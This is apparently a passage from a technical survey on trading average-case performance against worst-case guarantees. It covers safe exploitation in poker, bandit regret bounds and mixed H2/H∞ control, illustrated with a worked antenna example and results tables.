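| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 | 68 |

The near-equilibrium program averaged 56 against the same eight opponents. The best response to A60 lost 701 per hand to A80, while the restricted response to A60 lost 45 at worst. Profit rose steeply with exploitability and then flattened, as in the small example.

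Restricted responses also lost less when the model was slightly wrong. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. Against S1239, a best response to S1399 earned 75, while a best response to S1239 itself earned 106. A restricted response to S1399 earned 105 against S1239, and a restricted response to S1239 earned 111.

These programs are long out of date, but the steep first part of the curve still appears in newer work. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports a restricted response in Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game, that captured 46% of the possible gain against one opponent with 6% of the best response's exploitability.

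Not every game allows such a favourable trade-off. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) studies matching pennies, where two players each show a coin and one of them wins if the sides match. With a stake of 1, suppose the controller trusts its prediction with probability λ and otherwise tosses its coin. If the prediction is right, it earns λ on average, which is 1 − λ less than the best reply would earn. If the prediction is wrong, it loses λ on average, which is 1 + λ worse than the best reply. The paper proves that no strategy improves on this trade-off, so each extra unit of profit when the prediction is right adds a unit of loss when it is wrong.

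### Checking a response before playing it

A restricted response has a known p, but its exploitability depends on the model and the game. Li and Huang's program computes the exact exploitability of each new strategy before using it, and rejects any strategy that exceeds a fixed limit. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's profit, but cannot raise its exploitability above that limit.

The program starts from an equilibrium and counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations. It treats a habit as real only when the confidence interval for an action's frequency clearly excludes the equilibrium frequency. The interval must remain valid however often the program checks the data. The program then models the smallest deviation from equilibrium that the interval allows, and tries a few values of p.

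Li and Huang compared methods against 24 opponents in Leduc hold'em, playing 800 hands against each, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. The gains are averages over the last fifth of the hands.

| Method | Gain per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Best response once test bets have proved profitable | 0.034 | Not checked |
| Coin toss between equilibrium and best response to the model | 0.227 | 2.04 |
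| Restricted response, p = ½ | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response with checked budget | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The coin toss earned slightly more than the checked method but went almost 14 times over the budget. A fixed p of ½ stayed within the budget and earned nearly as much, so the check added little profit here. The check's benefit is that nobody has to guess p. In a smaller test, a fixed p of 0.7 reached an exploitability of 0.248.

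Li and Huang also tested the program against an opponent that pretended to have a weakness and then played a best response to the program's attempt to exploit it. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand with the budget and 1.25 without it.

The program missed the profit shown in the last row of the table partly because it was slow to detect weaknesses. Confirming that an opponent does something 28% of the time instead of 10% takes about 1,000 observations, but 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each group of situations. Among 12 opponents with many slight weaknesses, the program had acted on the weaknesses of one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000.

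The budget applies to each hand separately, so the permitted expected loss over 800 hands is 120 chips. Ganzfried and Sandholm's balance, by contrast, limits the total to zero. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) also sets a limit for each strategy. It covers games in which the opponent's cards often stay hidden, so the controller may play a hand differently just to gain information. These experiments must meet the same worst-case floor as every other strategy.

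### Regret

Learning theory has another measure of play against an unknown opponent, called *regret*. It is what the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, minus what the controller earned. Suppose an opponent throws rock 50 times, paper 20 times and scissors 30 times. Throwing paper every time would have won 50 rounds and lost 30, for a profit of 20 stakes. A controller that made 5 stakes has a regret of 15.

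A *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, is one where the controller sees only the payoff of the action it chose. Let there be K actions and T rounds, with losses between 0 and 1. Against an adversary, the lowest regret that an algorithm can guarantee is of order √(KT). If each action's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, regret can be much lower, of order

Σ (log T)/Δᵢ,

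where Δᵢ is how much more action i loses on average than the best action, and the sum leaves out the best action. For a long time, each rate had its own algorithms, and a designer had to know which kind of environment to expect.

*The best of both worlds* (Bubeck and Slivkins, 2012) presents one algorithm with close to the best regret whether chance or an adversary decides the losses. According to *Tsallis-INF* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018), the algorithm starts by assuming that chance decides them, keeps testing this assumption, and switches permanently to an adversarial method if the test fails. The switch adds logarithmic factors to the regret against an adversary, and the algorithm must know the number of rounds, T, in advance.

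Zimmert and Seldin's own algorithm never tests anything. It keeps an estimate Lᵢ of each action's total loss. After choosing an action that had probability w, it adds the observed loss divided by w to that action's estimate. An action chosen one time in ten therefore counts ten times over when it is chosen, which makes the estimates right on average. The next probabilities are proportional to

1/(Lᵢ − x)²,

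where x is a number below all the estimates that makes the probabilities add up to 1 once the algorithm's learning rate is taken into account.

A rough calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. If action i loses Δ more per round than the best action, its estimated total loss is about Δt higher after t rounds. The learning rate falls like 1/√t, which makes the probability of choosing the action about 1/(Δ²t). Each such choice adds Δ to the regret, so the expected regret from this action in round t is about 1/(Δt). Over T rounds this adds up to about (log T)/Δ. Against an adversary, the same rule keeps regret at order √(KT).

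Large constants can delay the benefit of a logarithmic bound. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) proves a regret bound of 32√((K − 1)T) against an adversary and, if losses are random and a single action is best, one of 256 Σ (1 + ln T)/Δᵢ. With two actions and a gap of 0.1, these bounds are 32,000 and about 37,900 after a million rounds, so the logarithmic bound is still larger. After 100 million rounds, they are 320,000 and about 49,700. Zimmert and Seldin prove tighter bounds for a refined version of the algorithm, which eventually come within a factor of two of the best possible for random losses. In their experiments, the standard methods UCB1 and Thompson sampling, which assume random losses, had almost linear regret in some adversarial environments.

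Their result concerns *pseudo-regret*, which compares the controller with the action that is best on average rather than the one that turned out best on a particular run. If two actions each lose 1 with probability ½, every strategy has zero pseudo-regret. But over 10,000 rounds one of them will be luckier, and the average shortfall against the luckier one is about 28. Auer and Chiang proved that an algorithm with the best pseudo-regret when losses are random cannot also have the best expected regret against an adversary that adapts to its choices, or the best bound that holds with high probability.

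### Low regret is not a minimum payoff

Suppose the commuter chooses between the car and the bicycle each morning and wants low regret in minutes. The car is the better fixed choice, at 33 minutes against 45, so a good learner ends up driving almost every day. It is late on about 100 of the first 1,000 mornings, but its regret is still small because always driving would make it late just as often. If regret were measured in late arrivals instead of minutes, the bicycle would be the better choice, but a bandit learner would have to try the car to find that out.

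In a zero-sum game, a bound on regret gives some protection. The best fixed action earns at least as much as the equilibrium mix would have against the same moves, so over T rounds of a game with value v, the controller's expected total is at least Tv minus its expected regret. If regret grows like √T, the long-run average is at least v, but the total can still fall short of Tv by an amount of order √T, which may be about 1,000 stakes after a million rounds. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule allows no shortfall, but *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule doesn't guarantee how much it will win from a weak opponent.

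Müller and colleagues give an algorithm with both kinds of guarantee for symmetric zero-sum games, whose value is zero. With costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, its expected total loss over T rounds is at most 1, and its regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. It therefore wins an amount proportional to T against an opponent with a fixed weakness.

The algorithm begins by playing the equilibrium mix almost all the time and following a learner's advice with a tiny probability. When the equilibrium mix has done much worse than some fixed action, the algorithm doubles the learner's share and starts a new phase. Relative to the equilibrium, phase k can lose at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ by the algorithm's estimates, and the algorithm leaves the phase only after gaining at least that much in it. The gains from earlier phases come to at least

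1 + 2 + … + 2ᵏ⁻² = 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1,

so the overall loss is never more than 1. This is again a balance of past winnings, with a starting credit of one unit.

In three-card Kuhn poker, over 1,000 rounds, the new algorithm lost nothing to an equilibrium player or a standard learner, while the standard learner lost money to both the equilibrium player and the new algorithm. Against an opponent who always bluffed with a jack, the equilibrium player won nothing. The standard learner lost at first and then won. The new algorithm played cautiously at first and then won at the same rate as the standard learner.

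The guarantee requires an equilibrium that uses every action with at least some minimum probability δ, and the regret bound grows in proportion to 1/δ. Lattimore showed that, under bandit feedback, no algorithm can have constant regret against one fixed action and still have low regret against all the others, because an algorithm that almost always takes one action learns almost nothing about the rest. If the equilibrium leaves some actions out, the algorithm can ignore them, but it then misses any gain that only they could bring.

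Rock-paper-scissors has δ = ⅓, so the algorithm can exploit an opponent who throws only rock while risking an expected loss of at most two stakes (one unit on the scale from 0 to 1). However, if it is set up for a million rounds, its constants imply that each phase lasts about 18,000 rounds against this opponent, and that the algorithm needs about 230,000 rounds before it follows the learner completely.

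## Linear control with average and worst-case disturbances

In linear control, the state is a list of numbers that change continuously, such as positions and speeds, and a disturbance can shift them by any amount. Control engineers have combined an average with a worst case here since the late 1980s, long before Bruyère and colleagues did so for graphs.

### One gain, two costs

Suppose the wind pushes an antenna off its target, a damped spring pulls it back, and a motor helps. If x is the antenna's distance from the target, u is the push from the motor and w is the push from the wind, a simple model is

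dx/dt = −x + u + w.

Larger systems have the same form, dx/dt = Ax + Bu + w, where A and B are matrices and x, u and w are lists of numbers. The simplest controller sets u = kx, where the *gain* k is constant. The designer wants to keep both the error and the motor's effort small, so the cost at each moment is x² + u².

The **H2 cost** is the long-run average of x² + u² when w is *white noise*, a random signal with equal power at every frequency. The **H∞ cost** is the largest possible value of

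(total of x² + u² over time) / (total of w² over time),

over all disturbances with finite energy, if the antenna starts on target. Engineers call these totals the *energy* of the output and of the disturbance. The H2 and H∞ *norms* are the square roots of the two costs.

A sine-wave disturbance makes a linear system respond with a sine wave of the same frequency. Let G(ω) be the ratio of output energy to disturbance energy at frequency ω. Then

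H2 cost = (1/2π) ∫ G(ω) dω and H∞ cost = max G(ω),

so the first depends on the area under a curve and the second on its highest point. (With several disturbances, the first formula adds up their effects and the second takes the worst combination.) For the antenna,

G(ω) = (1 + k²) / (ω² + (1 − k)²),

which is highest at ω = 0, a steady wind. The two costs are therefore

H2 cost = (1 + k²) / (2(1 − k)) and H∞ cost = (1 + k²) / (1 − k)².

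The H2 cost is lowest at k = 1 − √2, or about −0.414, and the H∞ cost is lowest at k = −1. The stronger gain works better against a steady wind but wastes effort on fast gusts.

The *mixed H2/H∞ problem* is to minimise the H2 cost while keeping the H∞ norm at or below a limit γ. The antenna example uses γ² = 0.52. No controller can meet the limit if γ² is below 0.5, and the limit has no effect if γ² is above 0.586, because the H2 optimum already meets it.

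### Minimising a bound on the average

The mixed problem turned out to be much harder than either of its parts, so Bernstein and Haddad (1989), in *LQG control with an H performance bound*, replaced the average with an upper bound that is easier to minimise. In the antenna example, the variance X of the position under white noise solves

2(k − 1)X + 1 = 0,

and the H2 cost is (1 + k²)X. Bernstein and Haddad's method adds a term to this equation:

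2(k − 1)X + (1 + k²)X²/γ² + 1 = 0.

This quadratic has a real solution only if (1 + k²)/(1 − k)² is at most γ², which is the worst-case (H∞) limit. The extra term is positive, so the new X is larger than the true variance, and (1 + k²)X is an upper bound on the average (H2) cost.

*Mixed H2/H control* (Khargonekar and Rotea, 1991) approached the problem through convex optimisation, where any locally best solution is also the best overall. *Mixed H2/H control for discrete-time systems via convex optimization* (Kaminer, Khargonekar and Rotea, 1992) showed that constant gains are nearly optimal in discrete time when the controller can measure the whole state.

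Pai, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control*, studied algorithms that adjust the gains directly, as reinforcement learning does. The set of gains that meet the limit is not convex, but they prove that any gain at which the slope of the bound is zero is a global optimum. Such a gain may not exist. For example, if the cost counts only the motor's effort and the H∞ norm must be strictly below 1, the designer wants k as close to zero as possible, but k = 0 is not allowed because its norm is exactly 1.

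The controller with the lowest upper bound does not always have the lowest average cost. With γ² = 0.52, the bound is lowest at k = −0.783, where it equals 0.783. The true H2 cost there is only 0.452, but a gain of −0.667 also meets the limit and lowers the cost to 0.433. Minimising the bound can change the chosen gain even when the limit doesn't matter. In an example equivalent to two copies of the antenna, Pai and colleagues set γ = 3.5, far above the H2 optimum's norm of 0.77, but the bound is still lowest at a gain of −0.4193 instead of −0.4142. The difference in cost is negligible here, but a designer cannot tell from the bound alone how much a better controller could reduce the cost.

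Changing the disturbances can also make the problem tractable. *Mixed H2 and H∞ performance objectives. II. Optimal control* (1994) lets white noise and a disturbance of bounded power act on the system at the same time, and gives explicit formulas for the optimal controller. In both the mixed problem above and the combined requirement, the two tests instead apply to the same controller under separate assumptions.

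### Why the exact optimum has infinite order

The *order* of a controller is how many numbers it must carry forward from one moment to the next. A constant gain has order zero. If the controller can measure the whole state, a constant gain can solve either the H2 or the H∞ problem. If it has only noisy measurements, a controller whose order equals the number of states in the system can solve either one.

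Megretski (1994) proved in *On the order of optimal controllers in the mixed H-2/H-infinity control* that, for a broad class of systems, the exact mixed H2/H∞ optimal controller has infinite order whenever the H2-optimal controller violates the H∞ limit.

For the antenna, a constant gain of −0.667 reaches the limit of 0.52 only in a steady wind and stays below it at every other frequency. The exact optimum instead holds G(ω) at 0.52 for all frequencies up to about 0.58, and above that G(ω) falls as 1.218/(ω² + 2). A controller of finite order cannot produce this shape, because its G(ω) is a ratio of two polynomials, and such a ratio is constant everywhere if it is constant over an interval.

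| Design for the antenna | Gain | H2 cost | H∞ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2 optimum | −0.414 | 0.414 | 0.586 |
| Exact mixed optimum | Infinite order | 0.420 | 0.520 |
| Best constant gain within the limit | −0.667 | 0.433 | 0.520 |
| Lowest upper bound | −0.783 | 0.452 | 0.507 |
| H∞ optimum | −1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The limit raises the average cost by 1.4% for the exact optimum, 4.6% for the best constant gain and 9.2% for the design with the lowest bound. Meeting two requirements together can take unlimited memory even when meeting either one alone does not, as with infinite-memory strategies on finite graphs. Here, though, controllers of finite order can get arbitrarily close to the optimum.

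### Computing the optimum and then approximating it

For decades, designers worked with finite-order controllers from the start. In *Design of optimal mixed H2/H∞ static state feedback controllers*, Halder, Hassibi and Kailath (1998) called the mixed problem largely open and gave an algorithm for computing constant gains. The same year, *Multiobjective H2/H∞-optimal control via finite dimensional Q-parametrization and linear matrix inequalities* described a sequence of increasingly large convex problems whose solutions converge to the true optimum.

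Apkarian, Noll and Rondepierre (2008), in *Mixed H2/H∞ Control via Nonsmooth Optimization*, fixed the controller's order and minimised the true H2 norm. Fixing the order keeps the number of unknowns small. For a system with 100 states, one sensor and one motor, a controller of order two has nine unknowns, while the usual convex methods would add about 10,000 auxiliary variables. However, the algorithm guarantees only a local optimum.

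*Optimal Infinite-Horizon Mixed H2/H∞ Control* (Malik, Kargin and colleagues, 2024) gave the first exact solution, which applies to discrete-time systems whose controller can observe current and past disturbances. The paper shows that the optimal controller is also the best one for a different kind of random noise, which has extra power at the frequencies where the H∞ limit binds. For the antenna, this noise is white above a frequency of about 0.58 and reaches 5.4 times the normal power at frequency zero. The controller in effect responds to a mixture of the nominal model and an adversary, much like the restricted Nash response in poker.

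Their algorithm finds this noise by repetition:

1. Start with white noise.
2. Find the best controller for the current noise, using only past and present disturbances.
3. At each frequency, calculate the noise power at which the response would exactly meet the limit. Use this power, or the power of white noise if that is higher.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the noise stops changing.

Although the controller has infinite order, a short list of numbers determines it, one for each state of the system, so the algorithm only has to find that list. Malik and colleagues develop the algorithm for systems with a single disturbance input and prove that it converges when there is also only one state. In their tests on a larger system, runs from different starting points moved closer together with each round, which suggests that the algorithm converges there too.

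An engineer cannot build a controller of infinite order, so the last step is to approximate it. Malik and colleagues approximate the noise spectrum by a ratio of two polynomials of a chosen order, minimising the largest error across frequencies. Checking whether a ratio of that order can achieve a given error is a convex problem. The resulting controller's order is the system's order plus the approximation's.

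They tested the method on standard models of an aircraft (four states) and a chemical reactor (eight states). Each cell gives the H2 norm, then the H∞ norm.

| Controller | Aircraft, γ = 60 | Aircraft, γ = 68 | Reactor, γ = 10 | Reactor, γ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2 optimum | 54.28, 81.31 | 54.28, 81.31 | 6.06, 14.01 | 6.06, 14.01 |
| Exact mixed optimum | 57.92, 60 | 54.94, 68 | 9.2, 10 | 6.17, 12 |
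| Low-order approximation (aircraft 1, reactor 2) | 58.14, 60.36 | 54.94, 69.46 | 9.3, 10.05 | 6.21, 12.09 |
| High-order approximation (aircraft 6, reactor 8) | 57.92, 60.07 | 54.94, 68.07 | 9.2, 10.008 | 6.17, 12.01 |
| H∞ optimum | 58.94, 58.94 | 58.94, 58.94 | 9.94, 9.94 | 9.94, 9.94 |

Tightening the worst-case guarantee worsens average performance only slightly at first. For the reactor, lowering the H∞ norm from 14.01 to 12 raises the H2 norm by less than 2%, but lowering it further to 10 raises the H2 norm by almost half.

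Every approximation in the table exceeds its limit, by at most about 2%. If the limit is strict, the designer should solve the problem with a slightly lower γ and check the norm of the finished controller.

The same group found that other robust control problems also have optimal controllers of infinite order. *The Distributionally Robust Infinite-Horizon LQR* (Hajar, Kargin and colleagues, 2024) studies controllers that minimise the average cost under the worst noise distribution near a nominal one, and *Infinite-Horizon Distributionally Robust Regret-Optimal Control* (2024) applies the idea to regret. In both cases the researchers compute the optimum and then approximate it. *Reliable Autonomy Under Uncertainty* (Kargin, 2025) presents this as a general method that yields stabilising controllers of finite order with provably near-optimal performance.

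*System Level Synthesis* (2019) approximates the problem by considering only controllers that end the effect of each disturbance within a fixed number of steps. The resulting loss in performance shrinks exponentially as the number of steps grows.

Other recent work extends the problem to systems with an infinite-dimensional state, such as the temperature at every point of an object. *A Riccati Approach to Mixed H2/H∞ Closed-Loop Games for Infinite-Dimensional Stochastic Systems* (2026) treats the controller and the disturbance as players with different objectives. It proves that a solution exists, though in general not for every time horizon. In a heat-equation example with γ = 0.09, the solution covers the full horizon.

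### A limit on a ratio

An H∞ limit bounds the ratio of total cost to disturbance energy, so the total cost it permits grows with the disturbance, whereas the worst-case threshold in the combined requirement is fixed. With γ² = 0.52, a disturbance with energy 1 can cause a total cost of at most 0.52, but one with ten times the amplitude has energy 100 and can cause a total cost of up to 52.

A designer who knows the disturbance's maximum energy can turn the ratio into a threshold for the total cost. If the wind's energy never exceeds 10, the total cost is at most 5.2 on every run. But an antenna that hits its end stop may break even if the total cost is small, so the designer needs a limit on the largest value of x. If the wind's push never exceeds 1 in either direction, x never exceeds 1/(1 − k), which is 0.6 for a gain of −0.667.

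*ℓ1 control* minimises the largest output relative to the largest disturbance. Even without an average to optimise, it can require complicated controllers. Meyer (1988), in *Two properties of l/sub 1/-optimal controllers*, described a family of one-state systems whose optimal controllers can have arbitrarily high order.

If the noise is Gaussian, a linear controller that responds to the state cannot keep the motor's effort within a fixed limit on every run, because gusts can be arbitrarily large and the controller responds in proportion. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) therefore limits only the probability that the input is too large.

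A ratio is the natural guarantee when the model may be wrong. If the antenna's spring is weaker than the designer thinks, the error acts like a wind proportional to x. The system stays stable if the gain of this unmodelled feedback, multiplied by the H∞ norm, is less than 1. The H2 optimum can therefore tolerate any unmodelled gain below 1.31, and the mixed optimum any below 1.39. Khargonekar and Rotea interpret the mixed problem as seeking the best nominal performance compatible with robust stability.

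Minimising the H2 cost alone is sensible when engineers have measured the noise well and trust the model. An H∞ limit is more useful when the model leaves out vibrations, delays or changes in the equipment, and a fixed threshold is the better guarantee when crossing a physical limit would cause damage. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) takes a mixed approach for LIGO, where feedback systems hold the suspended mirrors in place. The controllers add noise that can hide gravitational waves at low frequencies, so they need to keep this noise low as well as remain stable.

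### The charge of excessive caution

A common criticism of H∞ control is that it is designed for a disturbance that rarely occurs. The worst disturbance for the antenna is a steady wind, and the H∞ gain of −1 does better than the H2 gain only at disturbance frequencies below about 0.91. Its cost is 28% higher than the H2 gain's at a frequency of 2, and its average cost is 21% higher under white noise.

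*On the Regret of H∞ Control* (2022) measures this loss by comparing an H∞ controller with one that is given the whole disturbance in advance. Its upper bound on the loss grows with the difference between the actual disturbance and the worst case that the H∞ controller was designed for. The guarantee therefore causes little loss when the actual disturbance is close to that worst case.

The mixed problem addresses much of the criticism. For the antenna, a limit of 0.52 gives most of the H∞ controller's protection and raises the average cost by 1.4%. But the designer still has to choose the limit γ, and setting it close to the lowest achievable value restores most of the H∞ controller's caution.

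Another response is to change what counts as the worst case. *Regret-optimal measurement-feedback control* (2020) minimises the largest value of

(controller's cost − benchmark's cost) / disturbance energy.

This ignores costs that the benchmark could not have avoided either. If the benchmark for the antenna knows the whole disturbance in advance, its ratio at frequency ω is 1/(ω² + 2). The largest regret ratio is then 0.086 for both the H2 and H∞ gains, and 0.052 for a gain of −0.667. The H2 gain's regret is largest in a steady wind and the H∞ gain's is largest at a frequency of about 1.7, so a gain between them does better on this measure. But low regret does not cap the total cost, because the benchmark may also do badly in the worst case. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that regret-based designs can be less conservative but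 may have a higher worst-case expected cost.

A third response is to let the adversary choose only among noise distributions within a distance ρ of the data. Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, compare the resulting controller with one designed for the true distribution. The extra average cost grows at most in proportion to ρ when ρ is small, and at most in proportion to ρ² when ρ is larger.

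Reducing ρ safely takes data, because the set must still contain the true distribution. In Martin and Belgioioso's bound, the number of samples needed to keep the extra cost within a fraction ε grows like 1/εᵈ, where d counts every disturbance and measurement error over the whole time horizon. With one state, one sensor and five time steps, d is 10, so halving ε multiplies the number of samples by about 1,000. This is an upper bound, so a particular system may need far fewer. As with the robust return of an MDP, the protection applies only to an average, not to every run.
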